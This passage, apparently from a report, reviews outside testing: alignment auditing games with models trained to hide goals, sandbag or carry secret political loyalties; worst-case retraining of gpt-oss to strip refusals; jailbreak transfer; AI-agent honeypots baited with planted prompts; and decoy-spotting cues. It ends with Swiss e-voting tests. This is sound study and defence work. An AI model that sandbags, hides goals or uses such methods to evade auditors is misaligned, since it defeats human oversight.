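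Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can repeat it from the same starting point without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and a system combining the findings of many agents found it 42 percent of the time. Tools for studying activations and for searching the training data were both key. The agents may succeed less often on other models, because Anthropic had developed them on the same challenge.

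Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoders in a game where auditors looked for a model's hidden motivation without access to its training data. Auditors found the motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoders, and less than 3 percent of the time with only other tools. Anthropic explains that the earlier tools had worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the training data. The result matters for open models because developers who publish weights often keep the training data private.

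### When looking inside helps

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

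| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many varied prompts to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The first four rows are black-box methods, and the last is white-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Agents sometimes followed false leads from a tool and neglected questions that would have worked. The models that researchers had pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

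The word "black-box" is misleading here, and these results contradict Casper and colleagues less than they seem to. The best methods need no knowledge of the model's internals, but they need control over the exact input text, including parts that a chat service normally writes itself. Anyone with the weights has that control, while a customer may not. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found much the same pattern with models that knew a secret and denied knowing it. White-box tools consistently helped an auditor guess the secret, but methods that wrote the start of the model's reply worked better.

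*Pando* (2026) helps explain when a model's internals are worth studying. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any white-box method. Gradient-based methods had an advantage when the model gave no explanation or a misleading one.

A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors examined five models, two of which sandbagged. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and studying activations. They classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled the other three as sandbaggers. With 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a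 coin for each model.

Retraining was still the most useful method. Retraining on a single correct example of a task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, and could reasonably retrain every model before testing it.

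In the hardest of these cases, knowing more about the model's training helped more than questioning it cleverly. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it and behaved normally elsewhere. Five fixed black-box methods never detected the loyalty when the auditor didn't know the politician's name. When the auditor did know it, the detection rate for the main models ranged from 0 to 17 percent. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, although its precision fell. This check would not have been possible with the weights alone because it required access to the training data.

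All these games use models that researchers deliberately gave flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training.

### Access without a copy

Developers have good reasons to keep their weights secret. The weights are expensive to produce, and a thief who copies them gets the model without the developer's monitoring. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI law, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

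One proposed middle course is "de facto white-box" access, which lets the tester run any procedure on the model, including retraining, but not copy the weights. A developer could provide this through a special programming interface or in a secure research facility, with contracts like those that bind auditors in other industries. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI work under a related compromise.

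Controlled access would allow most of the experiments described above, and a developer could include the training data, which public releases often leave out. But the developer still chooses the testers and can end their access. Published weights are open to people the developer would not have invited, including critics and criminals.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could then retrain the models, so testing how often the published versions refused harmful requests would have revealed little about the risk. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore acted as a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They produced versions of the larger model that almost never refused,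 and tried to make others as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

The researchers compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. On four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. It never beat o3 on hacking tests, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

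OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained versions stayed below "High", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Testing retrained versions was more demanding than checking only the released one, but OpenAI ran the test on its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training examples or better tools might have produced a more dangerous model. On the other hand, they didn't retrain the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it probably was.

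They also point out another weakness in the comparison with rivals. If each new open model is three points more capable than the last, no single release looks important, but ten releases add 30 points. A developer therefore has to consider the total danger as well as the increase from each release.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the biological material in some of the training data, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model without that reduction. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites more encouraging evidence that filtering harmful topics out of training data makes misuse harder. Both results could be right, since a model can still learn a lot from half of the material.

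#### The public challenge

Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI opened a contest for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on the day of the release, with a prize fund of $500,000. The contest drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Unlike contestants in most of the AI contests described earlier, they could use the model's weights.

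The model resisted standard harmful prompts well, but one entry, *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), found that it sometimes fell into endless repetition and behaved unpredictably when a request mixed permitted and forbidden material. A contestant could have found these problems without the weights.

Another team made better use of the weights. It found that the model could treat text from a user as its own reasoning about OpenAI's rules, and confirmed this by examining the activations. The blogger Durner, who also took part, writes that the finding also held for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. A black-box tester could have found that the attack worked, but would have had much weaker evidence about why.

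### Stronger open models

OpenAI's reassuring result applied to gpt-oss in 2025, and open models have become much stronger since. The US government's CAISI has tested several of the leading Chinese ones:

- CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model of its time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.
- It tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.
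- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". An open model's safeguards mainly protect people who use the published version as intended. Measurements of the model's abilities are a better guide to what a malicious user could do after retraining it, but they may be too low if the evaluators didn't retrain the model themselves.

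### Do flaws in open models carry over to closed ones?

If an attack on an open model also works on a closed one, anyone can prepare it in private before using it on the closed model. Researchers could use the same method to find flaws that the closed model's developer ought to fix. The jailbreaks that Zou and colleagues developed on open models in 2023 worked far better on some closed models than on others, and recent results vary just as much.

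After the 2026 prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL. None worked on Claude Opus 4.5, 1 percent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25 to 64 percent worked on less robust models. The organisers published 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model.

*JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks on an older Qwen model. These transferred least often to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and at intermediate rates to Google's Gemini models. But in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), 76.7 percent of attacks developed on one open model drew harmful content from closed OpenAI and Google models, and 22.5 percent drew answers with the highest harm rating.

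Part of the difference comes from how success is defined. An attack in the competition had to cause one specific action, usually without leaving the user any clue, while a jailbreak only has to produce an answer that a judge considers harmful. The model used to develop the attack also matters. *ContextualJailbreak* found that attacks developed on larger open models transferred better, and in the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models worked on many others. Attacks on open models may therefore transfer more often as those models become harder to break.

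The competition doesn't show how well attacks transfer when the attacker uses the weights, because contestants reached even the open models through a website. A low transfer rate also doesn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker can prepare many attacks and try them all. But the attacker would have to try them where the developer could notice.

### Who benefits from a release

Much of the research in this section is evidence for publishing weights. Sheshadri, Taylor, Cywiński, Lamerton and their colleagues all built their test models from open ones, so they didn't need a developer to approve each experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues also released their 56 models, so others can check their results or try new tools. But publishing weights, like publishing source code, doesn't ensure that anyone competent will examine them.

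The main argument against publication is that it also helps people who want to misuse the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The previous year's report says that people had already altered many open models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. A developer can't stop people who have the skill and motive to alter a published model, although many users lack one or the other, and not every altered copy causes harm.

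After publishing a model's weights, the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. Users of ordinary software usually want a fix because the flaw puts them at risk. Prompt injection also puts users at risk, so an open model's users have good reason to install a safer version. But a person who wants dangerous information from a model has good reason to keep the old one. For flaws that hurt the user, publishing weights therefore works rather like publishing source code, but it works much less well for flaws that the user wants to exploit.

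The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends considering staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and monitors the results. Staging allows some testing before the weights are out, when the main controls pass to the websites that distribute models and the companies that build products on them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Kimi K3 as already available, with its weights due on July 27, up to 11 days after launch. Outside testers can do useful work in that time, but only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel the release of the weights because of what they find.

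## Honeypots that record real attackers

A honeypot is a decoy system that records real attackers, who don't know they are being watched and whom the operator doesn't choose. It reveals which attacks people are trying, whereas invited testers find attacks that could work.

### Building and running a decoy

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes Ollure, a decoy that imitates Ollama, a program for running open-weight AI models on one's own computers. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and a search engine for internet-connected devices lists nearly 20,000 copies that strangers can reach, so the decoy doesn't stand out.

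Ollure, the decoy, copies Ollama's replies and error messages. It lists models that are supposedly installed and gives prepared answers to prompts, with no AI model running behind it. It initially responded faster than Ollama, which could have exposed it as a decoy, so the researchers timed Ollama and added matching delays. A visitor who asks for a model that isn't loaded waits more than 50 seconds.

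An operator can connect the decoy to the internet and wait for automated scanners to find it, as Elzer and colleagues did. An operator can also advertise it, which brings more visitors but changes which kinds of visitors come. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, for example, gave their decoy domain names that suggested defence work, listed it on search engines that hackers use, and spread it over ten internet addresses in various countries.

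The operator records each request with its time and source. Ollure treats requests from the same address and software as one session until 30 minutes pass without activity. Session counts only roughly indicate the number of attackers, since one person can use many addresses and several people can share one.

Operators need to contain visitors because an attacker could use the decoy against someone else. Ollure can't run a visitor's commands. A decoy that lets visitors fetch their own tools needs some outgoing connections, which the operator has to limit. Even simple decoys can be misused. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) points to a flaw in older versions of Cowrie, a widely used decoy that imitates a remote-login service. Visitors could make Cowrie send unlimited requests to other sites, helping to knock those sites offline.

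The last step, interpreting the recorded traffic, takes judgment. Security firms and universities also scan the internet, so the operator has to separate their traffic from that of attackers before counting attacks.

### Simple decoys and full systems

A low-interaction decoy imitates the basic features of a service, while a high-interaction decoy is a complete system that an attacker can take over. Medium-interaction decoys fall in between, with some working functions. Simple decoys need few enough resources to run in large numbers and give an intruder little to misuse, but they record only the first steps of an attack. With a full system, operators can see which files an intruder looks for after breaking in and what the intruder installs, but they must monitor it closely, contain it strictly and restore a fresh copy after each break-in.

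Elzer and colleagues ran two simple versions of Ollure and two medium ones, which remembered what a visitor had done and answered easy prompts. About as many addresses contacted the simple versions (1,799) as the medium ones (1,859), and the median visitor sent two requests to the simple versions and three to the medium ones. An operator who only wants to count scanners therefore gains little from the added realism, though neither version could show what an attacker would do with a working model.

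Language models can also make a decoy convincing. *Honeyval* (2026) gave a model the technical description of a web application and let it write every reply. The visitor never reaches a real application, so the risk of a takeover is about the same as with a simple decoy, but the decoy can respond to requests nobody prepared for. The study tested these decoys against AI hacking agents that could report a suspected honeypot and leave. Each side could spend up to $10 per run.

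The limit matters more on the open internet, where the busiest visitor to Ollure's simple versions sent 63,690 requests. At a hypothetical price of one cent per reply, answering that visitor with a language model would have cost $637. Operators can also use language models to analyse their records, but attackers wrote much of the text in those records and could plant instructions in it. HIVE-AI, another AI decoy, needed defences against such prompt injections in its analysis software.

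### Who turns up

Almost any contact with a decoy is suspicious, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, but most contact is far from a serious attack. Over 84 days from June 29, 2026, Ollure recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, mostly automated searches for Ollama services and checks of which models they offered. Less often, visitors tried to run their own code, install cryptocurrency-mining software, use up the machine's resources, tamper with the models, or inject prompts.

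The total number of interactions is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The mean was 104 interactions per address, but the median was only two or three, and the busiest address accounted for about 22 percent of the total. Having several decoys also mattered more than where they were placed. About 65 percent of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and only 8 percent contacted all four, so an operator with one decoy would have missed much of this activity.

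Attackers can find a weak system quickly. In the summer of 2021, the security company Palo Alto Networks put 320 decoys online with deliberate weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. Attackers compromised 80 percent within a day and all of them within a week. Scanners look for these weaknesses constantly, so the result doesn't show how soon someone would find a less familiar one.

Decoys occasionally record an attack before the public knows about the vulnerability. Amazon's decoys, for example, recorded the early PHP2Shell attempts that it dated to October 17. An operator who keeps old recordings can search them once the details come out. OffSeq did this too, and found that a feature typical of the main attack never appeared on its decoys in the six weeks before October 20. OffSeq has far fewer decoys than Amazon, which may be why it saw nothing earlier.

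Large numbers of decoys still give a poor view of careful attackers. If a share d of all reachable systems are decoys, an attacker who picks n systems at random hits at least one decoy with probability

1 − (1 − d)^n.

Suppose 1,000 of the about 41 million PHP services on affected versions were decoys. An attacker who tried 100,000 services at random would have a 91 percent chance of hitting at least one decoy, while one who tried 24 would have a 0.06 percent chance. Someone who wants to break into a particular ministry doesn't choose at random and has no reason to touch someone else's decoy.

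A defender who wants to catch someone targeting a ministry has to put decoys inside the ministry's own network. Anyone who touches one has already broken in, or works there and is looking around where they shouldn't. The defender can also leave honeytokens, which are fake passwords or links that nobody should use. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) argues that these traps benefit from confirmation bias. Most things on a network are real, so attackers tend to assume that everything is, even when they see signs that something is fake.

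### How attackers recognise decoys

Decoys usually leave out parts of the systems they imitate. A decoy may give the same reply every time, ignore an unusual but valid request, or answer slightly too fast. Once someone publishes one of these signs, anyone can use it to find decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study that identified 7,605 decoys across the internet by sending each a single packet of data. Operators had not updated 27 percent of these decoys in the previous 31 months, so even old signs could still identify them.

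Cordeiro and colleagues also tested whether AI attackers notice these signs. Three models attacked 11 network set-ups containing decoys and real services, and produced 1,544 reports. With ordinary instructions, they correctly identified 19 percent of the decoys. When the instructions also explained the known signs and how to interpret them, they identified 97 percent, and wrongly called the real service a decoy only 0.7 percent of the time. The models saw nearly the same evidence in both cases, but seldom took it as a sign of deception without the explanation.

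The difference between these rates would matter a great deal to an attacker. A recent survey of industrial control systems on the internet estimated that about one in five was a decoy or otherwise abnormal. If 200 of 1,000 such systems were decoys, an attacker that skipped every decoy it recognised would still waste effort on 162 of them at the lower rate and six at the higher one. It would also wrongly skip about six of the 800 real systems. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave AI attackers a limited budget and a similar rule for skipping suspicious machines, and found that the rule helped them spend the budget on real ones.

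The 97 percent figure applies to three open-source decoys whose signs were already public. An operator who changes a decoy's standard replies should do better, at least until someone publishes the new signs. An attacker who recognizes a decoy can also do more harm than leaving its log empty. Cordeiro and colleagues disabled one decoy while it still appeared to be online, and altered the data that another showed to later visitors. They had tested the decoys as outsiders, and they reported the flaws to the maintainers.

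Defenders can exploit attackers' suspicion of decoys by making real machines look like them. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) tested this, along with the usual method of making decoys look like real machines, in a game where people played hackers on a network of 40 systems and lost points for attacking a decoy.

### The Tularosa experiments

The best evidence on how skilled people react to decoys comes from a controlled experiment that Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe in *The Tularosa Study*. More than 130 professional red-teamers took part over two days and spent one of them attacking a simulated company network. The network had 50 real machines, and for about half the participants it also had 50 decoys that looked much like real machines in a scan but never let an attack succeed. The researchers told some participants in each group that there might be deception on the network.

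*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 people. The table shows averages per person, except in the first row.

| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits they reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
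| Detected uses of one well-known exploit on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Minutes until the first decoy alert | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Decoy alerts of all kinds | – | – | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| Alerts for attempts to log in to a decoy | – | – | 461 | 118 |

Participants reported far fewer successes when there were decoys. Everyone who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so an attentive defender would have been warned every time. Half the machines were decoys, and 52 percent of the commands that named a particular machine named a decoy, so participants did no better than if they had picked targets at random.

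Some of the effect is dilution, because twice as many targets leave less time for each. That would protect a network even if attackers weren't confused, but the participants did seem confused. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), those who believed there was deception were more likely to express self-doubt and frustration. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

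People who were told about the deception reached the decoys sooner and scanned them more, probably because they were looking for the trick, but only 11 of them tried to log in to one, compared with 22 of those who hadn't been told. A defender who mainly wants to protect a network might therefore announce that it contains decoys. Someone who wants to record how attackers work would do better not to announce them, since a visitor who never logs in reveals very little.

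Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, despite the drop from 8.4 to 4.8 in the table. Some participants still blamed their failures on decoys that didn't exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think a warning might work better on a real network, which has more odd faults that attackers could mistake for decoys. Their participants had only a day for a job that most said normally takes a week or more, and they faced no punishment if caught. With more time and more at stake, real attackers might find more of the decoys.

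### Decoys for AI attackers

Reworr and Volkov built their 2024 decoy to find out whether AI agents were already attacking systems on their own. They hid instructions in the text that visitors saw after connecting. An ordinary attack program would ignore the instructions, but an AI agent might follow them. A person might too, so the researchers also measured how quickly each visitor replied. In their tests, AI agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed longer to read and type.

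In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible AI agents. One of the eight replied in 1.7 seconds, but another often took more than ten seconds and was probably a person. The count also leaves out agents that ignored the planted text, people who used AI for only part of an attack, and attacks on other kinds of service. The decoy showed that autonomous AI attacks were rare on one kind of public server in late 2024, which is weak evidence of how common they are in 2026.

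Repeating the same test now could give a misleading trend, because developers train their models to resist prompt injection, and a decoy that depends on it will miss more attackers as models improve. If half of all AI agents obeyed the planted text in 2024, eight detections would imply about 16 agents. If only 5 percent obey it now, eight detections would imply 160. (Both percentages are invented.)

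*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring attackers to provide information before they get something they want. A decoy might require a written explanation of a change before it hands over a set of fake credentials. Models differ in how they write such explanations, and some give their own name when a form asks for it. Using both the writing and the names, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. They also identified the harness, the software that carries out the model's actions, from four candidates in 92 percent of runs. When they told the agents to give a false name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped.

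The researchers ran these agents themselves and knew the list of candidate models in advance. When the method relies on writing style, it picks the closest model on its list, so it would misidentify a new model and perhaps an open one that an attacker had retrained. Even so, defenders rarely get better evidence. Palo Alto Networks once identified DeepSeek as the model behind a real attack, but only because the attacker had left log files exposed.

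Ollure adds some evidence from outside the laboratory. It recorded requests from people looking for free computing power and others that tried to make the supposed model use tools. Tool use would be valuable to an attacker if the model were connected to a company's files or email. Ollure had no model behind it, so it couldn't show whether any of these requests would have worked.

AI evaluators also use "honeypot" to mean a scenario that tempts the model itself to misbehave. For example, they might leave a password where the model will find it and suggest that nobody is watching. The model is both the party being deceived and the system under test, whereas the operator of a security honeypot learns about outside visitors. Contact with a security honeypot is suspicious in itself because an attacker had to go looking for it, but evaluators put the model into the scenario, so only taking the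 bait counts against it. Both kinds of honeypot are less informative if they are recognised, since a model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

### What the PHP2Shell decoys proved

Reports of the PHP2Shell attacks in October 2026 often mixed up three things: an attempt, a successful attack on one server, and an attack that works on many servers. Decoys provided good evidence of the first two.

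OffSeq's simple decoys received suspicious requests from nine addresses in the first 48 hours. The decoys had no working PHP to take over, so no attack on them could have succeeded. Four of the nine addresses, including the earliest, sent requests that were consistent with the attack but lacked its clearest sign. The first request with that sign came on October 21, more than two hours after the patches. This weakens OffSeq's evidence that attacks began before the patches.

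Much larger counts had the same limitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses by the morning of October 26. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Cloudflare, which protects real websites, counted millions of attempts by October 22, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked so far. These numbers show how much attackers wanted to use the vulnerabilities, but many attackers were running code that didn't work, and a single attacker could add thousands of attempts by leaving a program running overnight.

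Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity set up decoy servers running unpatched PHP that attackers could take over. Karimi recorded 35 takeovers and could trace each one from the incoming request to the program it started. The takeovers proved that attackers had working code, but not that it would work on an ordinary website, because Karimi had deliberately set the servers up to make the attack easier, and said so.

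GreyNoise recorded two successes in about 209,000 attempts, or roughly one in 105,000. That rate isn't the chance that an attack on a vulnerable server would succeed, because many of the attempts used broken code and many probably went to decoys that nobody could take over. Both successes came from the same address, about an hour and a half apart, and a skilled attacker apparently needed very few tries.

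When real victims are attacked, the damage is real, but investigators often can't tell how the attacker got in. Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm the link. Sophos, another security company, also retracted a report of a successful attack, according to Greig. A full decoy has complete records, so its operator can see how the attacker got in.

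Few attacks succeeded on the decoys, which was consistent with what happened to most websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reported at the end of October that the expected wave of mass attacks had not come. However, Corvin reported 24 compromised firewalls in four countries, and an attacker who chooses so few targets is very unlikely to hit a decoy by accident.

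## Several methods tried on one system

Most studies of outside testing look at one method on one system, so their counts can't show which method finds the most. Suppose a bug bounty finds 30 weaknesses in a program that contains 300, and a penetration test finds 15 in another program that contains 20. The bounty found twice as many weaknesses, but only 10 percent of those in its program, while the penetration test found 75 percent. Nobody knows how many weaknesses a real program contains, so researchers can't correct the counts this way.

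When people try several methods on the same system, there are the same weaknesses for each method to find, but that doesn't make the comparison fair. One group may have more skill or time than another, or may test the system after the developer has fixed what the first group found. People may also count the results differently. At least one of these problems affects the result in each of the four comparisons below.

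### The 2019 test of Swiss e-voting

Swiss Post, the national postal service, provides an online voting system to some of the country's cantons. In 2019 it was preparing a new version, built with the company Scytl, that was supposed to produce proof that nobody had tampered with the votes. Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish the source code, which it did on February 7. From February 25 to March 24 it held a "public intrusion test", in which anyone who registered could attack the system during a mock vote.

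About 3,200 people from 137 countries signed up to try to break into Swiss Post's voting system, according to the company's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019). They sent 173 reports, and Swiss Post and the authorities confirmed 16, all in the lowest severity class. Nobody got into the system or changed a vote. Meanwhile, readers of the published code sent 84 reports. Swiss Post accepted 28 of these, and three described critical errors. It then withdrew the system from the vote planned for May 19.

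The number of people who registered for the test overstates how many actively took part. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* cites the final report of SCRT, the company that oversaw the test. Of the 3,186 people who registered, 822 asked for voting cards for the mock vote, and 80 sent in a report. The rewards offered ranged from 100 to 50,000 francs, but the 16 confirmed findings earned about $2,000 in total. Participants could also read the source code, so the attackers and the code's readers weren't two separate groups.

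### A proof that a dishonest server could fake

The first critical error concerned how the system mixes votes. Before the votes are counted, several servers in turn shuffle them and change their encryption so that nobody can connect a voter with a decrypted vote. A dishonest server could replace some votes, so each server must publish a mathematical proof that it passed on the same votes it received.

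The proof depends on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A server fixes a number without revealing it, and can't change it later. In simplified form, the server commits to a number *a* by choosing a random number *r* and publishing

C = H^r × G^a,

where H and G are public numbers and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime. If nobody knows how G and H are related, the server can't find a different *a* that gives the same C. But suppose the server knows a secret number *e* for which G = H^e. Then C = H^(r + ea), and the server can claim any *a* it likes by adjusting *r*. With e = 3, r = 10 and a = 1, the exponent is 13. The server can later pretend that it had committed to a = 2 with r = 7, because 7 + 3 × 2 is also 13.

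In Swiss Post's code, each server generated these public numbers by raising a fixed number to random powers. A server that kept the powers could work out *e*. *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that the server could then alter votes and still publish a proof that passed every check, and included working examples. An honest server would discard the powers, but nobody could verify that it had. The remedy is to derive the numbers by a public procedure, so that no server can build them from powers it knows.

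The intrusion test could hardly have revealed this error. Only someone who already controls a shuffling server can exploit it, and SCRT acknowledged that participants had no direct access to the back end. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) notes that the flaw offers no way into the system. Even a participant who had broken in and exploited it would have seen a normal result. Ten times as many attackers would probably have made no difference, but someone who understood the proof could see the problem in the few lines of code that generate the numbers.

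Few readers can understand the proof, though. Lewis and colleagues later learned that Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern had found the same error independently. Three discoveries within weeks suggest that the error wasn't hard to find for a specialist who looked at that part of the code. The people who found it were all researchers, and probably few of the 80 people who reported findings in the intrusion test had the same training. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the code from the effect of knowing the mathematics.

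The terms of access could easily have deterred these readers. Anyone who registered to see the code had to agree to wait until 45 days after their last exchange with its owners about a vulnerability before publishing it. Lewis and colleagues never registered, and instead used an unofficial copy circulating online. They then agreed on a timetable for publication with Swiss Post and the government.

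*How not to prove your election outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) describes further errors, including one that let a tampered voting program submit a nonsense vote while showing the voter the right confirmation codes. The same error also affected the older version that four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation because an attack would have left invalid votes that officials would have noticed during decryption.

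Scytl had also produced a formal proof of the system's security. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof was wrong, but it assumed that the shuffle was sound and left out how the servers generate the public numbers, where the error was.

### Swiss Post's bounties and yearly tests since 2021

Swiss Post started again in 2021, publishing the code and documents of a future version and offering ongoing rewards for finding weaknesses in them. Its *Continuous improvement of the e-voting system* lists six high-severity findings up to December 2024, and none that the company rated critical.

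| Date | What the weakness allowed | Found by | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | An intruder in the servers could gather information for guessing voters' confirmation codes | Thomas Haines | €7,500 |
| June 2021 | Someone controlling parts of the servers and a canton's offline component could learn how people voted | Véronique Cortier, Alexandre Debant and Pierrick Gaudry | €40,000 |
| September 2021 | Malware on a data carrier could attack the offline computers that set up an election | Ruben Santamarta | €15,000 |
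| October 2021 | Someone controlling a voter's device, the voting server and one control component could invalidate a vote without the voter noticing | Swiss Post's staff, working from an analysis by government-appointed experts | None |
| August 2023 | A server could carry out the same cryptographic step twice, though other protections prevented this | Florian Moser | €10,000 |
| December 2024 | Specially named files could run commands in the software that produces voting cards | Abdel Adim Oisfi | €8,000 |

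Three of the six require an attacker who already controls part of the servers, and two others concern software that voters never use. A stranger attacking the voting website would have had little chance of finding them.

The first two findings came from a private bounty program to which Swiss Post invited over 1,500 hunters. In nine months they sent 39 reports, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme*. The two on cryptography, both from academic cryptographers, earned €47,500, or 96 percent of the money. Seven on server configuration or coding practice earned €1,950 in total. Swiss Post rejected 27 and was still examining three. The other invited hunters seem to have found much the same kind of problem as the attackers of 2019, such as outdated software components and weak encryption settings.

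Haines found the 2019 error on his own, earned the first large bounty in 2021, and was one of the experts whose analysis for the government led Swiss Post's staff to the October finding. Because he contributed to all three, a comparison that credits one finding to open code, another to a bounty and the third to a hired review would partly reflect his involvement rather than differences between the methods.

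Swiss Post has also repeated the public intrusion test, which Swiss law now requires for trial operation. The results were modest until 2026. In 2022 it paid one hacker 500 francs, according to Swiss Post's *Hackers put e-voting system to the test* (2022). In 2024 it offered up to 250,000 francs for manipulating votes undetected, but paid a total of 4,500 francs for one person's single finding, according to Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* (2024).

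Testers submitted 26 reports in the 2025 test. Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025) records that none concerned the cryptography or the source code. Only one report earned a reward, of €500. It described behaviour that Swiss Post had intended, and the company clarified the documentation in response.

In July 2026 participants sent 85 reports, and Swiss Post confirmed six. Rewards came to about 38,000 francs. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) lists one of the six as high severity, one as medium and four as low. The high-severity weakness could have affected the availability of the voting server but not the votes themselves. Attacks on a running server are well suited to finding availability problems.

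Swiss Post had changed the test that year by giving 20 selected testers more ways to examine the system in detail. Dauner doesn't break the findings down by group, so it's unclear how much these testers contributed to the better results. Two other changes may also have contributed. The number of internet addresses that reached the test system rose from 2,600 to 5,479, and AI tools for finding vulnerabilities had improved a great deal within the year. If Swiss Post published which testers found what, outsiders could learn much more about the value of wider access.

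### Four methods on the same health records

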